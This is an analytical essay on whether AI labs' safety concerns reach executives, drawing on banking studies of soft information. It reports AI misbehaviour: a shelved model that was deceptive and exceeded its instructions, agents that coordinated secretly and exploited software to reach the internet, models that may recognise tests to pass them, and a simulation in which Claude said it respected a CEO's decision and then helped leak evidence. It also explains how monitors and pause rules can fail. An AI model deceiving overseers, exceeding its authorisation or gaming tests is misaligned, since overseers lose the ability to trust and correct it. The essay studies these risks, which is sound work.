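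An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best people. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that they had "neutered" the company. The complaint is useful evidence because the source had no obvious wish to flatter the researchers, although a frustrated negotiator may exaggerate.

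The researchers' public conduct is also consistent with this. In September, Hubinger endorsed a former colleague's attack on Anthropic, his own employer, which would have been a serious risk at most large companies. He was still Anthropic's alignment lead in late November.

OpenAI disagrees about the cause. Its spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Executives had also been adapting to a political backlash, so they might have moved towards regulation without pressure from staff.

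Even if the researchers deserve all the credit, these victories were over donations, bills and contracts, where a researcher can say exactly what she wants and an executive knows how to provide it. A researcher who finds a model odd has no specific request to make, and she may also be junior. A famous colleague could raise her concern for her, but she would first have to convince him, which adds a handover.

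Resigning is the most dramatic way to use bargaining power, but an employee can do it only once. Coxon and Robinson can speak more freely now that they have left, but they won't be reading the next model's transcripts.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two worked on safety and alignment. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

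All three had recently posted about AI safety. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI announced the dismissals less than three weeks later. The timing alone doesn't show that the posts were the reason.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought that whether the company's response was justified depended heavily on the kind of information. He is right, because passing on the design of an unreleased model is quite different from telling an evaluator that a safety test doesn't work. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar breaches when they hadn't criticised it.

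The dismissals are weak evidence that concerns get lost, because the employees' general views were public and easy to understand. But they do weaken the idea that researchers can say what they like. Scarce skills may protect a researcher from being punished for an opinion, but not for what the company says is a breach of security rules. Someone with an unproved suspicion about a model has particular reason to discuss it informally with an outside expert, which now looks riskier.

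### A launch that failed its tests

OpenAI does sometimes hold back a product on safety grounds. On 28 September, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

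*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. These results were hard information, because an executive who had never used the model could compare them with the older model's and see that it had got worse.

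In 2025, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that had good numbers, although expert testers felt it was slightly off. It later cancelled Astra's launch when the numbers looked bad. We would expect this difference from the bank studies. But these are two decisions at one company, made 17 months apart, and in between OpenAI changed its rules and suffered the Hugging Face break-in. We also don't know whether anyone sensed that Astra was deceptive before the tests confirmed it, or what OpenAI would have done with only that person's word.

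The cancellation is evidence against the claim that leaders always choose speed. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of that claim, because OpenAI may have lost little by cancelling. It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, is dated 17 November. OpenAI might accept a delay of several weeks but not one of a year.

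### How far a lab resembles a bank

The Argentine bank had five levels of approval, similar to the four levels between the researcher and the board in the simplified lab. But the loan officers' grades stopped counting at about the point where decisions left the branch, so a lab whose researchers and executives share a building may lose less than its organisation chart suggests. However, the clearest known loss at OpenAI was between responders and the leaders in charge of the same kind of work.

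**Technical knowledge.** Some lab leaders are scientists. Amodei did AI research before he ran a company, and he could probably follow an argument about a flawed test better than a distant banker could follow one about a shopkeeper. But he would not have spent a month with the transcripts, as our researcher did. At the Chinese bank, a long working relationship between the officer and the branch president helped, and a scientist who has risen to the top may have little time to work with anyone. Expertise at the top can even discourage people below from informing themselves, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

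**Open messaging.** The Indian bank sent its files by post, whereas a lab researcher may be able to post a concern where an executive will see it, without going through a manager. Curi notes that many labs began with scientific cultures that prized openness, and some of this survives. For concerns that people can put into words, open messaging is probably the largest difference between labs and the banks. It helps less with a vague worry, which is just as unconvincing when it reaches the executive sooner, and arrives among everyone else's messages. Openness may also shrink as labs grow, and Anthropic has already stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all cleared staff.

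Researchers whose skills are scarce have bargaining power, which can make an executive give way but doesn't help him understand their concerns. That power belongs mainly to the people a lab needs to build better models, who aren't always the ones testing them for danger. High pay may also make researchers less cautious. The American bank that paid officers for loan volume got riskier loans, and a researcher who owns shares in her lab gains when a launch succeeds. I know of no study of whether this affects how lab researchers judge their own models.

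The analogy is weakest on outcomes, and the difference makes the labs' problem worse. A good judge might flag 80 percent of the cases that will go bad and 20 percent of the sound ones, while a poor judge flags 20 percent of everything. Both flag sound cases at the same rate, so they can be told apart only by the cases that go bad. If a loan officer handles 200 loans a year and 5 percent default, there are ten such cases each year. A good judge will have flagged about eight of them and a poor one about two.

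Now suppose that a lab releases ten models a year, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It will wait ten years on average for one useful case, and it can't learn much from one case. By then the researcher has probably changed jobs. If the lab listens to her and holds a model back, it may never learn whether she was right. If a model hides its misbehaviour, the lab may also have no visible failure to count.

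Labs could score researchers on how well they predict smaller failures, such as a model flattering users or exceeding its instructions, because these are common and show up within days or weeks. Nobody knows whether someone who predicts small failures well would also predict a catastrophe well. But without some record of this kind, an executive can't tell whose hunches deserve attention, and may reasonably give all of them very little weight.

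These differences suggest that labs should be better than banks at hearing concerns people can state, but no better, and perhaps worse, at judging concerns they can't. The third position is therefore strongest for public arguments over policy, where researchers can say what they want and colleagues can join them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most public evidence comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs or spoke to reporters, so it makes escalation look less successful than it is. Astra is an exception because OpenAI had planned a launch and the Wall Street Journal reported its cancellation.

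Public evidence probably also makes it look as if concerns are overruled more often than they are lost. An employee whose chief executive rejected her argument can describe what happened. If her team lead dropped the concern from a summary, she may wrongly assume that the leaders considered it and said no. The executive can't correct her because he never heard about it. We know about the gap between OpenAI's responders and their leaders only because the company had to reconstruct events after a break-in.

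Records tracing each concern up the hierarchy would answer this question better, especially if they included the decision-maker's reasons at the time. They would have to cover concerns that proved mistaken or that a team resolved without fuss. They would also have to be written before the outcome was known, because after an accident an executive can avoid blame by claiming not to have been told, and an employee can look good by claiming to have given a warning.

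Before each major launch, a lab could ask the executive to write down the most serious unresolved worry among the people who tested the model, then ask the testers whether they recognise it. If they don't, their worry was lost on the way up, and if they do and the launch goes ahead, the executive has overruled them and can explain why. Outsiders may eventually see some of the existing records. The Washington Post reported in September that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, although the investigation's scope was unclear.

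| What happens to most concerns | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They get lost | Details vanish between versions, and the executive can't state the concern | Bring the decision-maker closer to the person who has it |
| Leaders overrule them for money | The executive states the concern accurately, then cites revenue or a launch date | Give somebody without that interest the power to delay |
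| Leaders overrule them because of rivals | The executive states the concern accurately, then cites what competitors will do | Agreements or laws that slow every lab together |
| Researchers get their way | Plans change after staff object, even without test results | Protect their freedom to object, and extend it to less famous colleagues |

The right remedy depends on whether concerns are lost or overruled. If executives understand the concerns and launch anyway, a new reporting channel will mostly give them evidence that they listened. A committee with a veto can't block a launch over a concern that gets lost before reaching it. An agreement among the labs to slow down would give a researcher more time to work out what is wrong with a model that seems odd to her, but she would still need somebody to take her seriously.

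## Does turning a concern into a number or a written rule preserve it?

A number could help both when a concern would otherwise get lost and when leaders would overrule it. An executive who has never met the researcher can understand a failed test, and a rule against launching after one makes it harder for him to launch anyway. Labs already rely on capability thresholds, evaluations and risk reports to formalize concerns. Stein predicted that people would work harder to find things out if they could document them. But banks have tried for decades to formalize their loan officers' judgment, and the officers have often learned to get the number they wanted.

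### What a fixed rule can do

Some of the best evidence for a hard trigger comes from mortgages. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval whenever an application's figures crossed a set threshold. The bank moved the threshold during the study, so Berg could compare similar loans that did and didn't get this review. Bringing in a risk manager cut defaults by more than half. The bank used the threshold to decide which applications a risk manager had to review, not whether to lend, and a loan officer couldn't skip the review just because he felt sure of his client.

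A score can also make people more careful before anyone uses it. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, describe an experiment in which a Colombian bank introduced credit scores at randomly chosen branches. Loan officers' information became more reliable, mostly because they knew a score would be available and less because of the score itself. Presumably people exaggerate less when a colleague will soon have a figure to compare with their account.

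Written rules let people check afterwards whether anyone followed them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and published its lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk. The missing techniques seem more worrying than the delay, because weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is.

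Leaders can also rewrite a rule that binds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic publishes each version and a log of the changes, but they would have no such record if an executive stopped listening to a researcher.

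### Loan officers who add judgment to a score

Filomeni and colleagues studied a large European bank that gave its loan officers two ways to get what they knew about a company into its credit rating. A computer first rated the company from its accounts and payment record. The officer then filled in a questionnaire on topics such as the quality of the management, and a formula adjusted the rating based on the answers. Nobody at headquarters checked the answers, and officers could try out different ones before saving them. Officers could then override the rating, but they had to explain why in writing. Headquarters had to approve any upgrade, while the system accepted downgrades automatically.

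The study covered all 550 applications that the bank's corporate division handled from mid-sized companies in the year to September 2012. Officers changed the computer's rating in 44 percent of cases, and this share didn't depend on how far their branch was from headquarters. But distance made a large difference to how they did it:

| Estimated chance that an officer would | Branch close to headquarters | Branch far from headquarters |
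|---|---|---|
| Change the rating through the questionnaire | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| Improve the rating through the questionnaire | 1.5% | 17% |
| Override the rating with a written explanation | 24.2% | 4.9% |

("Close" and "far" are the 10th and 90th percentiles of distance.)

Distant officers put their opinions into the form that nobody checked, and the opinions they added there were mostly favourable. They largely stopped writing explanations, including for downgrades. Downgrades needed no approval, so the officers were withholding bad news even when nobody could reject it. Filomeni and colleagues think the officers feared for their reputations because reviewers at headquarters might read their explanations. A manager at headquarters who counted only how often officers used their judgment would not have noticed the problem.

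The researchers suspect that distant officers inflated ratings to get loans approved, since their bonuses depended partly on how much they lent. In the most distant branches, officers who needed someone else's approval adjusted the questionnaire 57 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for officers who could approve the loan themselves. The pattern reversed near headquarters, which bonuses alone don't explain. In the version published in 2021, Filomeni and colleagues found that distance on average had no direct effect on whether borrowers got into trouble, so the inflation may have done limited harm.

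Even among approved companies with the same finished rating, doubling the distance between the loan officer and the approver was associated with roughly 14 to 20 percent less credit. The approver apparently trusted a rating less when it came from farther away. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found something similar in small-business lending. Loan officers inflated their proposed ratings when a colleague had to approve them, and the colleague expected this and partly reversed it. An officer who reported honestly would presumably have had his ratings marked down too.

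Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues, in *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, used software to measure how positive or negative officers' written comments were in what appear to be the same 550 applications. The tone strongly predicted which companies would default, so useful information had survived being written down and sent up. But the tone had less influence on the decision when the decision-maker was further away.

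### Retyping the application until it passes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a European bank that tried to remove judgment from consumer lending. Loan officers entered facts such as income and debts, and a computer rated the applicant from 1 (best) to 24. It automatically rejected anyone beyond a cut-off, and officers couldn't override it. But they could change what they had entered and try again. Their bonuses depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid.

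In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The resulting rating of 12 missed the cut-off of 11. He raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. He then changed the debts to €19,000, apparently because he had second thoughts. The application failed again, so he changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

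Officers also corrected honest mistakes, so the researchers had to distinguish those corrections from manipulation. They had records of 442,255 attempts at 242,011 applications. In January 2009 the bank had tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11. Officers then made an average of 0.83 more attempts at each application that first scored 12, which was no longer acceptable. Among loans with a final score of 11, 10.1 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8 percent of the others. The difference was not significant for loans with better ratings. Honest corrections should have made all ratings more accurate, so this pattern is good evidence of manipulation. In the published study, Berg and colleagues estimated that the bank's incentives had reduced its return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

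The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. The earlier ones remained only in a risk-management system that most officers didn't know about. A lab's record of a passed safety test could mislead in the same way if the lab had failed an earlier version of the test, adjusted the instructions and run it again. The change might be a sensible correction or a way to get the answer the lab wanted, and a reader would need to see the earlier attempts to tell which.

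### Models that fail once lenders rely on them

A measure can also stop working even when everyone reports it honestly. The share of new American subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that were securitised, meaning bundled into tradable securities and sold to investors, rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. Investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan compared with the house's value, but not what a loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower. A lender who meant to sell the loan therefore had little reason to gather that information.

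*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines what happened as lenders came to rely on borrowers' credit scores and deposits. In 1997, those two figures explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders were using a lot of other information. By 2006, they explained almost half. The paper also fitted a statistical model of defaults to loans made between 1997 and 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, where a loan officer's judgment had been most useful.

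Lenders had once also checked borrowers with a credit score of 600 in person, but later the same score included people nobody had checked that way. Falling house prices explain part of the default model's failure, but about half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for them and kept the model up to date. Default models have also failed in periods when hardly anyone securitised mortgages this way, so the loss of soft information can't be the only cause.

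The same could happen to safety tests, though this is an inference. A test score may predict a model's behaviour well while researchers also read the model's transcripts and fix what bothers them. If the lab then relies on the score and moves those researchers to other work, the score may stay as good while the models get worse.

### Sixteen answers and a threshold

A capability threshold is a written description of the abilities in a model that would lead a lab to take some further step. It reduces what staff know about a model to whether the model is above or below the threshold. That result is easy to pass on, but it is the same for a model just below the threshold as for one far below it.

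In February 2026, Anthropic needed to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This was an attempt to make tacit knowledge explicit, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how it went.

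The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance, so someone who privately put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. Five of the sixteen participants chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

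METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of outside evidence such as its own tests and months of public use, and the survey alone wouldn't have persuaded it. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but if a lab rechecks only the worrying answers, mistaken reassuring answers stay in the total. This is uncomfortably similar to a loan officer retyping only failed applications, even if nobody at Anthropic meant to manipulate anything.

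Staff can also disagree about where a threshold lies. In April, Anthropic clarified that one threshold, which involved AI doubling the rate of progress, referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which a yes or no answer would conceal.

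### When a concern fits no test

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report therefore has a place for our researcher's suspicion that her model has learned to recognise the lab's tests. But a director reading that entry would learn only that somebody has thought of this kind of problem, not that one researcher has become much more worried about it in the past month, or why.

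There is no heading for her earlier feeling that the model was odd. Reviewers might not notice the gap either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the August report, so the reviewers had no way to learn of a worry that its drafters had left out.

A passed test can count against the person who raised a concern. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20 percent chance a model has a dangerous flaw. He expects a sound model to pass a certain test 95 percent of the time and a flawed one 30 percent of the time. The model passes, and he lowers his estimate to about 7 percent. But if a flawed model recognises the test and behaves well during it, it would pass as often as a sound one, and his estimate should stay at 20 percent.

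The executive and the researcher therefore draw different conclusions from the same result. Repeating the test widens the disagreement, because each further pass reassures him but gives her no new information. To settle it, they would need a different kind of test, which she may not know how to design. Until they have one, she can only offer a theory about why his number is meaningless, and someone who simply disliked the result would say the same thing.

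### OpenAI's plan after the break-in

OpenAI answered the Hugging Face incident largely with written rules. Its August 2026 report promised a protocol for misaligned behaviour, as part of the company's existing plan for safety incidents. Much of it was still in development. The protocol is meant to do the following:

- List the behaviours that staff must escalate, grade them by severity and fix a response for each grade. The examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security.
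- Make sure that somebody assesses and escalates these behaviours, whether an automated monitor or an employee spots them.
- Name the teams that must take part in a response, so that security and safety staff don't each leave it to the other.
- Settle who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders, and approve a restart.

OpenAI is also extending the automated monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. The monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

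Under the pause rule, the test stops if time runs out, so nobody has to prove danger as Thiokol's engineers had to. Pausing a test for half an hour is also much less disruptive than delaying a launch, so staff should find the rule easier to follow.

| Signal | Would the plan catch it? |
|---|---|
| A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, late May | Yes, if the team reports it, because both behaviours are on the list |
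| Responders trace an alert to agents in a hacking test, 27 June | Probably, unless they call it a false positive because hacking seems normal in such a test |
| Hacking tests restart, 7 July | Perhaps, since a named person would have to approve, but that person might still not know about the message board |
| Two employees email executives that monitoring is inadequate | No, because they are describing a weakness in the company and not a model's behaviour |
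| A researcher finds a model's explanations odd | Probably not, unless a monitor classes them as deception |

The row for 27 June depends on what "false positive" means. The on-call staff that day knew the activity was real but advised letting the test run. If the new rule lets staff dismiss an alert because they think real behaviour is harmless, the same people could make the same decision in less than half an hour. OpenAI would do better to reserve the term for cases where the behaviour didn't happen.

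The pause rule also applies only after a person or system has graded an alert as severe. Until then, the person with the vague worry still has to make her case. The grade is therefore likely to become the new cut-off, and a team that wants its experiment to continue has a reason to argue for a lower grade. Keeping a record of every proposed grade, including any later changed by staff, would make such pressure easier to detect, just as the forgotten system at the European bank exposed the retyped applications.

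False alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, catches nine in ten real problems and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. If a real problem occurs once every ten days, staff will get about ten false alerts a day and only one real alert every 11 days. After a few weeks, they may be very quick to assume an alert is false. OpenAI could get fewer alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more of the unusual cases.

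The plan goes beyond known behaviours in one respect, since OpenAI says it will use alignment audits to look for failures that its existing tests don't cover. An auditor who reads transcripts without a checklist might notice what bothers our researcher, but would then have to get somebody to act on it. A list of triggers can't help much with that, and it wouldn't have done much for the testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was off.

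### Writing it down when a court may read it

All of this assumes people are willing to put their concerns in writing. Companies sometimes discourage them from doing so because opponents in a lawsuit can demand internal documents.

In 2014, for example, American regulators penalised General Motors for its slow response to faulty ignition switches, which could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. They also published a 2008 company presentation that told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "Challenger" when writing about safety problems. An investigation commissioned by General Motors found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to.

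The presentation's underlying advice, to write facts and leave out opinions, keeps tacit concerns out of the record, because a tacit concern is an opinion until somebody proves it. The advice sounds reasonable, since a careless exaggeration can look terrible in court years later. But an executive who later reads the file will find the test results and other facts that seemed safe to write down, without the concerns.

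There is no public evidence that an AI lab has given its staff such a list, but the conditions for one exist. The states' demands for documents after the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI's employees good reason to think investigators may read what they write. A manager may also prefer to hear a worry in conversation, since a written warning makes it harder for her to claim later that nobody told her.

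A written record can also protect the person who makes it. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had raised the issue over lunch instead, the executives might honestly have forgotten. The possibility of a lawsuit therefore gives employees a reason to put their concerns in writing, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer that they don't.

### When an AI writes the summary

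A team lead with 40 pages of notes can now ask an AI model to condense them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models made broader claims than the originals, even when told to be accurate. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones.

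Those models are now old, and safety notes differ from scientific papers, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a lab today. The error could also either exaggerate a concern or hide it. "The model may have recognised the test in three transcripts" could become "the model recognises tests", which would cause more alarm. "We found no problem in the cases we tried" could become "we found no problem", which is roughly what happened to the engineers' doubts about Columbia, though no AI was involved.

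Labs also use AI to evaluate their models. A commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complains that most of the published results came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Such reviews are less informative than they seem if the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the model it is checking.

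The argument for using AI anyway is that there is too much material for people to read. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further incidents as serious as those four. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need more than 70 working years. But the first search also shows that a count can look reliable when some of the material was never searched, and Anthropic found the gap only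 because it was preparing to show material to an outside reader.

An AI model in the reporting chain won't necessarily soften bad news. *‘This is AI out of control’* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports on a simulation in which Claude worked as an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team and found conflicting results about a forthcoming model. Claude emailed the simulated chief executive, who said he had reviewed the evidence and would go ahead. It replied that it respected his decision, then helped a junior employee leak the evidence. The researchers built the scenario to test for this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice. But it suggests a new reason for executives to distrust a warning, since they may not know how much an AI model shaped their employee's beliefs.

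The larger change may come from research that AI agents carry out themselves. OpenAI's agents left their first request on the improvised message board on 12 May 2026, and the company doesn't report that anyone noticed the board until about two weeks later. By then the agents had found a weakness in another company's software and were using it to reach the internet, partly by sharing what they had learned with one another. A human tester who found such a weakness would normally have told the security team.

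In one way this information was easier to recover than a loan officer's impressions, because the agents had left it in files that investigators could read. But someone has to read such files in time and know roughly what normal looks like. Our researcher became uneasy because she had spent a month reading her model's transcripts. If an agent reads them for her and reports that every test passed, she may never sense that something is wrong.

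## Which structures keep unquantified concerns in front of decision-makers?

Suppose the researcher has read the transcripts herself and still finds the model odd. Whether an executive hears about it depends partly on how many people have to agree with her first. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same problem for business projects. Reviewers reject some good projects and accept some bad ones. An organisation can arrange its reviewers to make fewer mistakes of one kind, but it then usually makes more of the other.

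### How many people have to agree

In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve it alone. The same arithmetic applies to a concern on its way up a lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer passes on a serious concern 80 percent of the time and a false one 30 percent of the time, and that the reviewers judge independently:

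| Who has to pass the concern on | Serious concerns that get through | False concerns that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 90% | 22% |

Whether one reviewer should be enough to pass a concern on, or both must agree, depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 concerns are serious. If either reviewer can pass a concern on, the lab catches 32 more dangers than if both must agree, but it also has 378 more needless delays. Requiring only one reviewer is therefore better if missing a danger is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless delay. That is surely true when the danger is a catastrophe, but it might not be when the concern is a chatbot's irritating tone.

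In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees and the cost of each extra review. In the example, a majority vote among three reviewers catches more serious concerns and lets fewer false ones through than a single reviewer does, but it takes up three people's time.

Executives might like a long chain of managers because it filters out nearly all false concerns. With four reviewers in a row, only 41 percent of serious concerns reach the top, but fewer than 1 percent of false ones do, so about 85 percent of the concerns an executive hears are serious. If any of the four could write to her directly, she would hear about nearly every serious concern and three-quarters of the false ones. Only 13 percent of the concerns she heard would then be serious, barely more than the 10 percent with no reviewers.

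These figures depend on reviewers being able to tell serious concerns from false ones fairly well. When a researcher can say only that a model seems odd, a reviewer might pass on 30 percent of the serious concerns and 25 percent of the false ones. A majority vote of three would then let through 22 percent of the serious ones and 16 percent of the false ones, so even fewer vague concerns would reach the top. If any one of the three could pass a concern on, 66 percent and 58 percent would get through. Rearranging the reviewers changes how many vague concerns reach the executive, who still can't tell which to believe. To do better, a lab has to help somebody judge these concerns, or make it easy to act before anybody can judge them.

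### The power to pause

A lab could let researchers briefly halt a test or postpone a launch without anyone else's agreement. In Stein's model, and in Aghion and Tirole's, people investigate more when they can act on what they find. The power to pause might therefore lead researchers to find problems that nobody would otherwise have looked for, as well as protect existing concerns.

A short pause needs much less justification than a long delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-day pause does 1 unit of harm, a month's delay does 30, and a serious failure does 300. The delay is worthwhile only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of preventing the failure, while the pause needs only a 1 in 300 chance. A researcher with a vague worry could therefore often justify a day's pause but rarely a month's delay. She might spend the day going through the transcripts with colleagues. But a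 day may be too short to work out what is wrong, and the lab would then have to decide about the longer delay with little more evidence.

In Toyota's car factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to look. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves that worker's station. Workers can therefore ask for help without first proving that the problem deserves a stoppage. But something odd in how a model explains its behavior may be harder for a second person to see than a badly fitted door.

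The evidence from labs is thin and mixed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers only alerts that somebody has already graded as severe. The power to pause doesn't help if the people who hold it aren't worried, as OpenAI's on-call staff apparently weren't in June 2026. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May might have used it, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the team could have stopped anything or wanted to.

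Pauses could also cause long delays. If 50 researchers share a training run and each halts it for one day a year, the lab loses 50 days. A lab could limit this by giving each researcher one or two pauses a year that she needn't justify. It would then have to avoid punishing researchers who used them, and avoid revoking them the first time someone used one in the week of a launch.

### Meeting the people who tested the model

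An executive could instead talk to the testers. In the bank studies, loan officers' opinions counted for more with people who worked near them or had known them longer, though contact may not have been the reason. An executive who meets with the researcher can read the transcripts that bother her and ask what she expected to see. After several launches, he may also learn how often her worries turn out to be justified.

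She may never ask for such a meeting, since many employees think it is wrong to go over their boss's head. An executive who waits for volunteers will mostly hear from confident people, so he could pick testers at random instead. Suppose he talks to five of a model's 40 testers before the launch. He has only a one in eight chance of picking our researcher, but coworkers often share a worry that nobody has raised, as Milliken and colleagues found. If ten of the 40 know about hers, and he asks each person what the team is most uneasy about, he has a 78 percent chance of talking to somebody who knows.

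Asking around takes an executive's time, and he can't do it for every model the company tests internally. Team leads may resent it, or write less careful summaries because they expect him to do it anyway. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, staff may also find out less for themselves if he is better informed.

The GPT-4o update is the closest evidence from an AI lab. But OpenAI hasn't said whether the people who decided to launch it talked to the uneasy testers or only read a line in a summary, so the case doesn't show whether a conversation would have made a difference.

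### Risk officers who don't answer to the business

An executive who understands a concern may still have reasons to launch. Banks have a similar problem because traders and lenders can earn more by taking risks that look harmless for years, so many banks appoint a chief risk officer to restrain them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the country's banking assets. According to an earlier version of the study (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), they judged whether a bank took its risk officer seriously by checking, for example, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also counted how often the board's risk committee met.

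Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with smaller extreme losses in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with its own past. In the 2010 version of their paper, which used a slightly different sample and measure, an increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in this kind of risk.

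A cautious bank might choose both a strong risk officer and safe investments, in which case the officer may not be the reason the investments are safe. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Banks that had the most extreme losses in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years, and didn't strengthen it more than the others did. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain their whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

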